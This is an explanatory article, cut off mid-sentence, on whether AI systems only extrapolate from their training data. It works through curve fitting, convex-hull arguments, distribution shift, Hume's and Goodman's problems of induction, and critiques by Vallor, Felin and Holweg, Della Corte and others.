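# Whether AI systems only extrapolate from their training data

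## What it means to say that AI only extrapolates

Most current artificial intelligence systems are built with machine learning. An algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, so engineers do not write out the rules the system follows. Those examples, which can be text, images, measurements or recorded experience, are the training data. A common criticism is that these systems can only extrapolate from that data. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, for example, argues that they learn from records of the past and can only project those records forward.

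Other critics make what sounds like the opposite complaint, that AI can't extrapolate. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that language models can only interpolate, and so can't make scientific discoveries, which require extrapolation. Both camps think AI is limited to its training data, and much of their disagreement is over the word "extrapolation". People use it for several different claims, at least one of which is true of anything that learns.

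### How a language model is made and how it answers

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it breaks the probability of a whole sequence into a chain of smaller ones:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. In the first stage of training, the algorithm shows the model real text and penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026) produces a base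 model.

This objective rewards good prediction, however the model achieves it. For example, a model can lower its penalty on the text "37 + 48 =" by storing the answer or by learning a general procedure for addition. Finding out which of these happens requires experiments on trained models, because the training formula allows either.

Developers then train the base model further. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes a typical order in which pretraining and two further stages produce the base model, followed by fine-tuning on worked examples, tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the algorithm adjusts it according to a reward. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check, in which the model attempts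 a problem many times, a program tests the attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more probable. Text that no person wrote therefore helps shape the finished model, and such text does not easily fit a description of training data as a record of the human past.

After training, the parameters normally stay fixed. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long series of intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before the final answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, which lets the model break a hard task into easier ones.

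People often say that such a model "just predicts", which can be mistaken for a claim that it predicts the future. The model predicts the next token, and it can do that without predicting the future, as when it writes out a proof.

### Inside the range and outside it

Interpolating means predicting for a case that lies among the known cases, and extrapolating means predicting for a case outside them. Both definitions depend on what counts as "among", which is obvious when each case is a single number.

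Suppose we have six points on the curve y = x², at x = 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. We fit a straight line to them by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total squared error. We then fit a quadratic, a curve of the form ax² + bx + c. Neither fit uses a point at x = 5, which lies inside the range, or at x = 20, which lies well outside it.

| Form of rule | Fitted rule | Prediction at 5 (truth: 25) | Prediction at 20 (truth: 400) |
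| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | y = 10x − 13.3 | 36.7 | 186.7 |
| Quadratic | y = x² | 25 | 400 |

The line is a fairly good summary of the data. It accounts for 92% of the variation in the six values, and between 0 and 10 it is never off by more than about 13. At 20 it is off by 213, while the quadratic is exactly right, as it would be even at 20,000. Both predictions at 20 are extrapolations from the same data, but the quadratic succeeds because its form matches the process behind the data.

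Fitting the data better would not have revealed the right form. We can add the term c · x(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 6)(x − 8)(x − 10) to x². The term is zero at all six points, so the new curve fits them perfectly whatever the value of c. When c is 0.00001, the curve gives 24.998 at 5 and about 497 at 20. When c is −0.00004, it gives 25.009 at 5 and about 13 at 20. These two curves and x² nearly agree inside the range of the data but differ widely outside it. A learner that picks x² from among them is relying on something besides the data, such as a preference for simple formulas.

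Neural networks also tend to extrapolate in particular ways, which don't always suit the problem. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on various curves, using a common unit called the ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. Outside the training range, the predictions almost immediately became straight lines. Lines fitted to them always scored above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers proved that this must happen for very wide two-layer networks. So a network of this type that has learned x² well between 0 and 10 will go wrong further out, because its predictions will continue in a nearly straight line. When the researchers used units that square their input instead, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic well, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers.

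These networks are far simpler than a language model, so a chatbot's performance can't be inferred from them. Not all networks extrapolate in a straight line, either. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that, as inputs such as images move further from the training distribution, predictions tend to settle towards a constant, often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. The small cases do still show that extrapolation depends on the model's form. Knowing that a question is outside the training range is not enough to predict whether the model will get it right.

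Even for single numbers, whether a task counts as interpolation or extrapolation can depend on how the numbers are represented. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, retells an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network handled nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. Marcus takes this as a failure to extrapolate. By size, however, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so returning it would be interpolation. In binary, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so returning an odd number would mean extrapolating to a final digit that was absent from the training data.

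### The convex hull, and why it settles so little

A photograph is thousands of numbers, so "between" needs a more general definition. The usual choice is the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of a group of points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. On a line, it is the interval from the smallest point to the largest. For pins stuck in a board, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under this definition, a prediction for a point is interpolation if the point is inside or on the boundary of the training data's hull, and extrapolation otherwise.

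*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that, under that definition, interpolation almost never happens in high dimensions. A point is inside the hull only if it doesn't lie beyond the training data in any direction, and more dimensions mean more directions in which it could. Suppose there are 100 training points, each with 100 independent coordinates. A new point from the same source falls between the smallest and largest known values of any one coordinate 98% of the time (99 times in 101), but it does so for all 100 coordinates only about 13.5% of the time. Even then, it is only inside a box drawn around the data, and the hull is smaller than that box, so the chance of landing inside the hull is lower still.

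For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues quote a sharp threshold of 2^(d/2) / d training points. As d grows large, a new point is almost certainly inside the hull if there are more training points than that, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. At 100 dimensions, the formula gives 2⁵⁰ / 100, or about 11 trillion.

That is a misquotation, but it doesn't weaken their argument. They credit the threshold to Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, whose theorem concerns all the points at once. With up to roughly 2^(d/2) points, almost certainly every point is a corner of the hull, so none lies inside the hull of the others. With somewhat more points, at least one almost certainly falls inside. Far more are needed before nearly every new point falls inside. That threshold is about d^(d/2) points and comes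 from a 2007 theorem of Pivovarov's, which *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) restates. At 100 dimensions it is roughly 10¹⁰⁰ points.

So the quoted theorem is right that new points lie outside when there are too few points, but its other half is wrong. The correction matters because a very large training set might reach eleven trillion examples, but none will ever contain 10¹⁰⁰. The exact threshold depends on the shape of the data. For points spread evenly through a cube, Frieze and colleagues give a threshold of about 2.14^d, which is still around 10³³ at 100 dimensions.

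Real data are not spread evenly through balls or cubes, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested standard image collections. They ran photographs from ImageNet, a collection with over a million training images, through a trained network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

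The test images in such collections come from the same source as the training images, and image classifiers label most of them correctly. An ordinary classifier extrapolates, in this sense, on nearly every photograph it processes. This makes it easy to prove that AI can extrapolate and to refute the claim that it only interpolates, but neither result reveals much about what AI can do. Balestriero and colleagues similarly conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will perform on new cases, and they ask for better definitions. Kimuya and colleagues nevertheless make leaving the hull one of three conditions, any one of which means a language model can't do a task. When text is represented as lists of hundreds of numbers, nearly every request would meet that condition, including all the ones that models handle without trouble.

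Defenders of the older view reply that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pixel patterns, and that a network may interpolate along that surface. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this argument. They point out that if the surface is curved, new points on it can still fall outside the flat-sided hull, even when the surface is a single winding line. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, responded by flattening the surface first. He trained image classifiers whose last internal layer held 128 numbers, then used a second network to compress those numbers to a handful and reconstruct the original 128. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in that compressed space the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull.

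Freeborn judges that both accounts are probably right, and it's hard to see how they could conflict, since they use different coordinates and what counts as extrapolation depends on the coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding may be more useful. Even in the compressed space, correct answers were more closely associated with being near the training examples than with being inside the hull, and the link with nearness was strongest in the best networks. This supports the view that networks work by interpolation, at least for the simple image classifiers he studied.

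For language models, *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses distance from the training distribution instead of the convex hull. It defines uncertainty as how badly the worst model of a given type could do on text up to a given distance away, among all those that fit the training distribution perfectly. This uncertainty is zero at distance zero. Further out, it depends on how much the perfectly fitting models can disagree with one another, as the three curves through six points did.

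### A different source, or a new combination

When engineers worry about a model handling unfamiliar inputs, they more often mean distribution shift than inputs outside the convex hull of the training data. The training distribution is the statistical source from which the training examples can be regarded as drawn, and a distribution shift is a change in that source between training and use. For example, a classifier trained on daytime photographs faces a distribution shift when it is used at night. Performing correctly under such a shift is called out-of-distribution generalisation.

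A model may have to predict outside the hull without any shift, and a shift can occur inside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that complex data force a model to predict outside the hull even when training and test examples come from the same source. For the second case, suppose the training values of x for y = x² are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and every later value falls between 4 and 6. The source has changed, but every new case is still within the training range. Shift is usually the more serious worry for someone deciding whether to trust a model, because a regularity that held in the old source may be absent from the new one.

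A third concept, compositional generalisation, means correctly handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. If the collection also has cows, some in deserts and some on grass, then a camel on grass is a new combination of familiar parts. With camel coded as 1 and cow as 0, and desert as 1 and grass as 0, the training pictures occupy three corners of a square. The fourth corner lies outside their convex hull, although neither of its coordinates is new.

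The correct prediction there depends on the form of the rule, as it did with the curves. If the effects of animal and background add up, the three known corners determine the fourth, and a learner that assumes addition will get it right, but the same learner will get it wrong if the two effects interact. A learner with a different bias might never separate the camel from the sand.

Much of the argument about AI concerns new combinations. Language has far more possible sentences than any corpus can hold, so a language model that couldn't combine familiar parts would be of little use. People dispute how far this ability extends and whether having an idea involves more than recombining parts.

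### Every learner goes by the past

In 1739, long before computers, the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the need for assumptions that go beyond the data. A person whose bread has always been nourishing expects the next loaf to be nourishing too. Hume asked what reasoning takes us from the past loaves to the next one. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's answer as a dilemma.

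The inference seems to rest on the principle that cases we have not observed resemble the cases we have. Logic alone cannot establish this principle, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes tomorrow. Experience cannot establish it either, because arguing that nature will stay uniform since it has been uniform so far assumes the principle. Hume concluded that no chain of reasoning supports the inference and that people make it out of custom. After seeing flame and heat together often enough, they come to expect one when they see the other. Philosophers have offered many replies, and some think the problem has no solution. But few would deny that people form expectations from past cases, or that they have to.

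In the twentieth century, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a problem closer still to that of machine learning. Even if we grant that the future will resemble the past, we still need to know in which respects. Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. Yet "all emeralds are green" implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that they will be blue. The observations don't rule out the second prediction. People reject it because they already have a view about which properties are fit to project from past cases to future ones, and "grue" isn't among them.

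The rival curves through the six points were numerical versions of grue-like rules. A learner that doesn't favour some possibilities over others in advance can't learn anything about new cases from the ones it has seen. Suppose a learner has seen ten coin tosses, all heads, and that it began by treating every possible sequence of eleven tosses as equally likely. Exactly two of those sequences start with ten heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. The learner therefore puts the chance of an eleventh head at one half, as it would have done before seeing any tosses.

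A neural network's architecture and training algorithm play the role that custom plays in people. They give the network built-in tendencies, such as the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found. Freeborn describes a hypothesis that current training methods favour simpler solutions, which would help explain why networks with enough parameters to memorise their data often generalise well anyway. These tendencies act as assumptions about how to project from past cases, and they may be good or bad for a given task. People also rely on past cases and such assumptions, so an objection to AI on that ground alone applies to people too.

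### Four claims in one sentence

"AI only extrapolates from its training data" can mean at least four things.

The dependence claim is that every output of a model derives from its training data, its design and its input. This is true, apart from the random draws the software makes when it picks tokens. It is also true of any other learner. The quadratic's prediction of 400 at x = 20 derives entirely from six points and someone's decision to fit a quadratic, and the prediction is correct. Hume held a similar view of people, that simple ideas are copies of sense impressions and complex ideas are combinations of simple ones. (He allowed a very modest exception, that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade, which lies between two others.) The dependence claim is about where outputs come from and puts no limit on what they can be. An argument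 from it to such a limit needs a further premise, usually one of the other three claims.

The pattern claim is that a model succeeds only where the answer follows patterns common in its training data. This claim can be tested, because it predicts that a model will fail on problems whose correct answer departs from the familiar pattern, even when the rule needed to solve them is simple and appeared in the training data. Researchers can build such problems. A better test is to train a model on data they control completely and check whether it has learned the rule or only its common instances. The claim could be true of only some models, or true of a model only in some subjects.

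The concept claim is that a model can combine existing ideas but cannot form new ones. A model that correctly applied known rules in very unfamiliar situations could disprove the pattern claim without disproving this one. The concept claim is also harder to test, because a critic can redescribe almost any new idea, including most human ideas, as a combination of older parts. A fair test has to define in advance what would count as a new concept. It also has to confirm that the concept was not already in the training data, which is difficult when the training set contains trillions of tokens.

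The last claim, the decision claim, is that people and institutions that rely on AI predictions to make decisions tend to repeat the past. For example, a bank might train a model on its old loans and lend only to applicants the model predicts will repay. It would never find out how the people it turned away would have done, so its next round of data would resemble the last. Testing this claim requires comparing decisions made with predictions against decisions made without them, to see which stay closer to past practice. A higher score on a reasoning test would not refute it, because the bank's model might be very accurate about the kind of customer the bank already has, and that accuracy would be the bank's reason for never trying any other kind.

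## The case that AI reflects the past

The idea that a machine can only return what people put into it is older than machine learning. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said machines often surprised him because he rarely worked out everything that followed from his own instructions. He also asked how anyone can be sure that their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught. He proposed building a machine that would learn as a child does, and said its teacher would often not know quite what was going on inside it.

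Today's systems learn, so the objection has moved from the programmer's orders to the training data. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues coined its best-known slogan, "stochastic parrot", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. They described a language model as stitching together sequences of words from its training data, according to how those words tend to combine, without reference to meaning. They also warned that a model can keep older social views in circulation after people's views have changed. Vallor developed this warning into a general argument about AI and time, most fully in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024).

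### Vallor's mirror

In her inaugural lecture at the University of Edinburgh in October 2024, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, Vallor compares a language model to a mirror. The learning algorithm is the polished glass, the data are the light, and the model's outputs are the image. Unlike in a household mirror, the light also polishes the glass, so more training data make the model reflect better. A user's question is new light falling on the finished surface, and the answer is a composite of what people wrote. Vallor says a reflection of a mind doesn't think, just as a reflection of a flame doesn't burn.

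Her argument about the past goes roughly like this:

1. A language model gets its abilities from records of what people have already said, written and made.
2. Training makes it better at reproducing the patterns in those records, especially the common ones.
3. Its outputs can therefore only extend patterns that already exist.
4. People, by contrast, can do things that nobody has done before.
5. So people who let such models plan their future will get more of the past.

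Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, quotes Vallor's book, which describes AI tools as "narrowly reflecting only the dominant statistical patterns in our data history". The word "dominant" matters because the records also contain rare and rebellious ideas, and a mirror that reflected those equally well would be much less conservative.

In a magazine interview, Vallor limits the mirror metaphor to models of human speech, writing, image-making and decisions that are built from large volumes of human data (Gordon and Vallor, 2024). She excludes AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because its data come from elsewhere in nature. Even the human data overrepresent men, English speakers and people who had early access to digital technology, and everyone else's intelligence is like light that falls outside the mirror.

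Chatbots often surprise their users. Vallor replies in the lecture that the surprise comes from artificial randomness, which draws on a wider spread of the same old data. The main control for this randomness is a setting called temperature. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. At a temperature of 2, these become about 59%, 26% and 15%. The less likely tokens now come up more often, but the three still rank in the same order, and the higher temperature adds no new information.

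Vallor is right about temperature taken alone, but randomness can still produce something new if a process then selects among the results. Biological evolution works this way, and so does reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

She also tested language models informally. When she asked them for styles of art that nobody had invented yet, they offered established ones such as bio-sculpture and multi-sensory art. When she asked a GPT model what kinds of stories nobody had written, it gave her variations on old themes. These answers fit her view, but she doesn't report asking people the same questions, and they might also struggle to name an uninvented art form on the spot.

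### The goat and the boat

Vallor's best-known evidence is a simplified riddle. In the original, a person has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can carry only one of the three at a time. The wolf will eat the goat if the person leaves them together, and the goat will eat the cabbage, so the solution takes several crossings, including one that brings the goat back. Researchers gave language models a version with just a goat and a boat. Vallor told New Humanist in 2024 that even the latest models proposed many trips back and forth, with nonsensical instructions, when the answer was to take the goat across in one trip.

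She concludes from this that the models only ever mirror common patterns, "even when they get the answer right."

The example is good evidence that those models sometimes follow a familiar pattern instead of answering the question, but it is much weaker evidence about their correct answers. A model that could only copy common patterns would fail the goat question, and so would one that can solve simple problems but confuses this one with the famous puzzle. To tell the two apart, we need to see how a model answers when something prevents that confusion.

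Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, described such a case to the Vox reporter Samuel in *Is AI really thinking and reasoning — or just pretending to?* (2025). Greenblatt said the model often does fine if the user warns it that the puzzle is a trick question, which is hard to explain if the model is relying only on the old puzzle. He added that people make the same kind of mistake. Someone who has just spent a month studying colour theory might explain a painting's blue sky by writing about the divine heavens, when the answer is that the sky is blue. Greenblatt was describing his own observations, without a controlled comparison, and researchers have since tested altered puzzles more systematically.

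When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, Vallor extended her view to it, telling Samuel that it was doing "a kind of meta-mimicry". She meant that o1 mimicked the process by which people come to write something, whereas earlier models mimicked what people had written. She saw no reason to expect something completely new from o1, since OpenAI hadn't dramatically changed the architecture and the model also got easy questions wrong.

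"Meta-mimicry" could mean that a model writes something that looks like working but has no bearing on the answer, or that it imitates a method well enough for the method to work. A child who learns long division by copying a teacher's steps can still divide numbers the teacher never used. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk whom Samuel also interviewed, agreed that the models do some meta-mimicry and objected only to sceptics saying that they "just" do that. She compared them to a student who isn't very bright but has memorised 500 physics equations, and needs only a little reasoning to work out which ones to apply.

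Vallor made all these statements in 2024. Her November 2025 talk, *Through the Looking Glass*, is about the damage that chatbots may do to people's thinking and mental health, not about what the models can solve. The models have since improved. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Vallor had said in her 2024 lecture that AI mirrors can't think their way out of a paper bag unless the shape of the bag was in the training data. Taken literally, that is now very hard to defend. It may still be true if any resemblance to earlier mathematics counts as the same shape, but then it also applies to most human mathematicians.

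### From old data to new results

The third step of the mirror argument wrongly treats the dependence claim as a limit on what a model can produce. Old material can yield new results. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used only past observations and an old theory to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off its expected path. Astronomers in Berlin looked there and found Neptune about one degree from the predicted spot.

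He had a theory, and a critic can say that this made the difference. But that argument depends on the theory rather than on the age of the data.

Vallor makes an exception for AlphaFold, which raises the same difficulty. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had already worked out, and it is useful because it predicts structures they hadn't. If learning from existing data confined a system to the past, it would confine AlphaFold too. Vallor could reply that the way proteins fold doesn't change, while societies can. That seems reasonable, but it makes the danger depend on the subject. Carrying old patterns forward may be fine for proteins and bad for hiring, but neither case shows a general limit on what a model trained on past data can produce.

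In *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, a review of Vallor's book, the philosopher Hudson (2025) bases his main objection on a comparison with people. People need only a few examples of a colour word to apply it in new situations, and Hudson considers a model's ability to generalise analogous. He also points out that AI systems can take in new data and adjust to feedback, as living organisms do. This is only partly true of today's chatbots, because their parameters normally stay fixed until developers retrain them, although users can supply new information with each question.

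Fernandez, who is otherwise sympathetic to Vallor, adds that language models reflect far more than a hand mirror does, so they can show people much that they don't already know. A thirty-year-old technique from another field, for example, may be new to the engineer who needs it.

Unlike some reviewers, Lee (2025) does not object to the inference. *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror* calls the argument about time Vallor's most original and consequential claim, but criticizes her for giving little technical detail and for sometimes making recommendations without concrete proposals for institutions and designers. The lack of technical detail is a bigger problem than Lee suggests, because whether a model can only extend common patterns depends on what training does to it, which a metaphor cannot establish.

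### The premise about an open future

People get no information from the future either, so Vallor bases the difference between people and models on agency. Following the philosopher Edmund Husserl, she says that people experience time as open, with something new always ahead. She takes from José Ortega y Gasset the idea of autofabrication, or self-making, in which people choose which future possibilities to make real.

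She gives an example from her own childhood. When she was bored and alone, she might pick up her mother's guitar and try to learn to play it. The guitar came to matter to her because she chose it, so a record of what she already cared about would not have pointed to it.

The best version of this premise is about decisions, and it doesn't require people to predict better than machines. Predictions estimate what is likely given what has happened, but people can decide to do something unlikely. In 1892 no self-governing country let all women vote in national elections, so a forecaster with perfect records would have found no precedent for it. New Zealand did it the following year. Even if the forecaster had been right about every earlier election, the records would have been a poor guide to what New Zealand ought to do.

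This is a good argument for the decision claim but a poor one for the claim that AI can't come up with anything new. Vallor says an AI storyteller has nothing at stake, because it has no future to make for itself. That might explain why a system would never take up a cause of its own, but it leaves open what it could do for a cause someone else has chosen. A campaigner could ask a model for the most persuasive case for a law no country has, and the model's having no stake in the law wouldn't make the case any worse.

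Vallor accepts some of this. In the conversation with Gordon, she says that models trained on past decisions about policing, benefits and hiring have picked up the biases in those decisions, but that better design could help counter such biases. An AI tool could flag applications that an institution is about to reject for the wrong reasons. Such a tool would still learn from the past, but it would help people end unfair patterns instead of repeating them.

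She also argues that people differ from models in being able to give and weigh reasons. She compares a model to a robot that a catapult flings to the top of a mountain. The robot may land on the peak, but it hasn't climbed, and she says a model asked how it reached an answer will make up a plausible explanation. Hudson replies that language models seem able to justify what they say. He also cites ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that made people feel heard and understood, but this example is less convincing because a program can do that without being able to justify anything. The catapult comparison isn't conclusive either, since it takes experiments to find out whether a model's stated steps produced its answer.

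### Theories that lead to new data

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from the data it has, whereas people form theories about causes and use them to decide what data to look for and which experiments to run. On their view, new knowledge often starts with a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence or against it. They call this a data-belief asymmetry, and a system that always matches its beliefs to its data would never have one.

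Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the American scientist Joseph LeConte argued from data on birds that people would never fly. No flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and the heaviest ones struggled to take off. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought human flight was impossible, and the aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting it in 1896. Someone who relied on this evidence and expert opinion would have given up.

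The Wright brothers studied birds too, but they looked at how birds position their wings when they bank and turn. They worked out that they had to solve three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. For lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested wings of various shapes. The tests produced measurements that no library had, and showed that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high.

The Wrights also learned from the past. They obtained records of earlier attempts from the Smithsonian Institution and studied Lilienthal's data closely. They differed from LeConte in what they chose to look at and in their ability to run tests. A language model that only answers questions can't build a wind tunnel, but that is a limit of its equipment. If someone connects it to a laboratory and lets it choose the experiments, it can get new data too, though it still has to choose them well. Going against the evidence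 is not a method of discovery by itself, since most people who do so are wrong. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case where the unlikely belief turned out to be correct, and that it is hard to tell such beliefs from delusions in advance.

They also compare how children and models learn language. By the age of five, a child has heard some 36.5 million words. They estimate that the latest models of early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens, roughly 350,000 times as many. They conclude that children must bring something of their own to learning, much as scientists bring theories. The figures suggest that children learn far more efficiently, but they don't measure what a model can do once trained.

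Felin and Holweg then imagine a language model from 1633, trained on everything published up to that year. They argue that, because most of those texts put the Earth at the centre, the model would dismiss as delusional Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun. They say it could not distinguish Galileo's correct belief from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's belief in astrology. On their account, a language model treats as true whatever its training data repeat most often.

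But next-token prediction would require the model to learn both systems. Its training data would include Galileo's own *Dialogue*, published in 1632, and training would penalize it for predicting Ptolemy's sentences in the middle of that book. Which system it used would depend on the question, though its default would probably still be the more common view. Most scholars with access to the same books also thought Galileo was wrong, so the thought experiment doesn't separate models from people very well. Galileo's great advantage was a telescope, through which he had seen moons circling Jupiter. This fits Felin and Holweg's point about seeking new data much better than their point about counting texts. Researchers can now run something like this thought experiment, using models trained only on old text.

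*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) replies to Felin and Holweg that pointing out differences between AI and human thinking isn't enough, and can lead people to underestimate the machines, as the parrot metaphor did. Felin and Holweg also think "stochastic parrots" underrates language models. They say in a footnote that they are describing past and present AI, and that future systems might replicate the kind of reasoning they regard as human. Their argument is therefore about the AI of 2024, and newer evidence can overturn it.

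### Mathematics from Babylon

A more recent argument comes from mathematics, where AI has had some of its greatest successes. In *All the math we will not see*, Della Corte (2026) asks readers to imagine that Babylon had today's AI technology in 600 BC, but only Babylonian, Egyptian and other pre-Greek mathematics to train it on. He doubts that anyone would expect this AI to produce Archimedes' results on floating paraboloids, or to find the curve down which a bead slides fastest from one point to another. He then asks whether an AI in London in 1550, trained on what was known then, would arrive at abstract branches of twentieth-century mathematics. Few people would expect it to, yet many are confident that today's AI could eventually replace human mathematicians. Della Corte calls this a double standard. He argues that mathematics isn't an extrapolation from its earlier state, because practical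 needs, historical accidents and changing tastes help shape it.

No Babylonian solved the problem of the sliding bead either. People took more than two thousand years to solve it, and each generation could build on the last. A fair test would let the Babylonian AI build on its own work too, by adding its results to its training data and training again. It might still stall, but we can't judge that from intuitions about a single round of training.

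Della Corte also gives a reason why AI mathematics might stall. He divides mathematical work into existing mathematics, stimuli from the real world, and the internal labour of whoever is doing it. The study of heat, for example, led to Fourier analysis, and mapmaking led to differential geometry. A human mathematician knows a tiny fraction of existing mathematics but lives in a world full of stimuli. An AI has vastly more of the mathematics but, he says, almost none of the stimuli. His premise is about embodiment, so it is more specific than the general remark that AI learns from the past. It applies less to an AI that gets its problems from physicists and engineers, who supply the stimuli.

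His conclusion is more modest than the Babylonian example suggests. He accepts that AI may keep producing results of the highest difficulty and quality, and may one day propose new paradigms. But he worries that if everyone uses the same few tools, mathematics will become more uniform, and people will never see the mathematics they would otherwise have created.

Nobody in this debate denies the dependence claim. The critics differ on the other three:

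| Critic | Pattern claim | Concept claim | Decision claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bender and colleagues | Yes | Not their main point | Yes, for social views |
| Vallor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Felin and Holweg | Yes, for AI up to 2024 | Yes, for AI up to 2024 | Yes, for decisions under uncertainty |
| Della Corte | No | Doubts it would have happened in the past, allows that it may happen in future | A version of it, about the direction of mathematics |

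An AI's proof of a hard theorem can therefore be strong evidence against Vallor's account of how models work without being evidence against Della Corte's worry, since he expects such proofs. Testing his worry would require comparing the problems that mathematicians take up with and without AI, to see whether the range is narrower with it.

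## The case that AI recombines ideas but does not form new ones

Many people accept that AI produces new results but doubt that it produces new ideas, so they accept the concept claim and reject the pattern claim. They think a model can combine existing ideas in ways nobody has tried, and that some of these combinations are valuable, but that the ideas themselves come from people.

Schneier and Rafi (2026), in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, make this case about mathematics. Bruce Schneier writes about computer security and Kasra Rafi is a mathematician. Their essay, first published in The Guardian in August, sorts AI's recent results into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture, where the hard part was finding the right example among a huge number of candidates. The others apply known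 techniques that experts on the problem didn't know or hadn't thought to use. For example, an AI used ideas from algebraic number theory to disprove the unit-distance conjecture in geometry. Schneier and Rafi think a number theorist looking for a counterexample would probably have found one, but no number theorist had a reason to look.

They count both kinds of result as creative, but they had not seen an AI solve a problem by "developing a substantial new conceptual framework". They argue that much of mathematics advances when someone identifies the objects that really matter to a question and builds a theory of them.

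This claim covers the record up to August 2026, and its proponents expect it to go out of date, probably soon. The record has already grown. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, working with the company's model Claude. But solving a famous and very hard problem doesn't necessarily require a new concept.

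Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also thinks that current models can't make the intellectual "leap" to something new (Imperatrice, 2026, *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*). In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins gives a reason to expect this limit to last. He accepts that computers can make discoveries, even ones beyond any human, when they work in a closed space such as a game with fixed rules or a set of clean data. BACON, a program that people in the 1980s said had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, worked on data that already fitted the laws, after people had collected the measurements and separated them from the noise. Collins argues that frontier science requires new language for problems nobody foresaw, and that people invent this language as members of a scientific community.

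Collins is right about BACON, but his argument about language depends on whom a system works with, and that can change. An AI that helped run experiments every day and discussed them with the team would have at least some of the involvement he thinks AI lacks.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who developed it long before chatbots. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she calls an idea or artifact creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new in history or just new to the person who has it. A girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve is being creative, although Shakespeare made the comparison first. It is harder to give a language model the same credit, because its training data almost certainly includes *Macbeth*.

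Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity:

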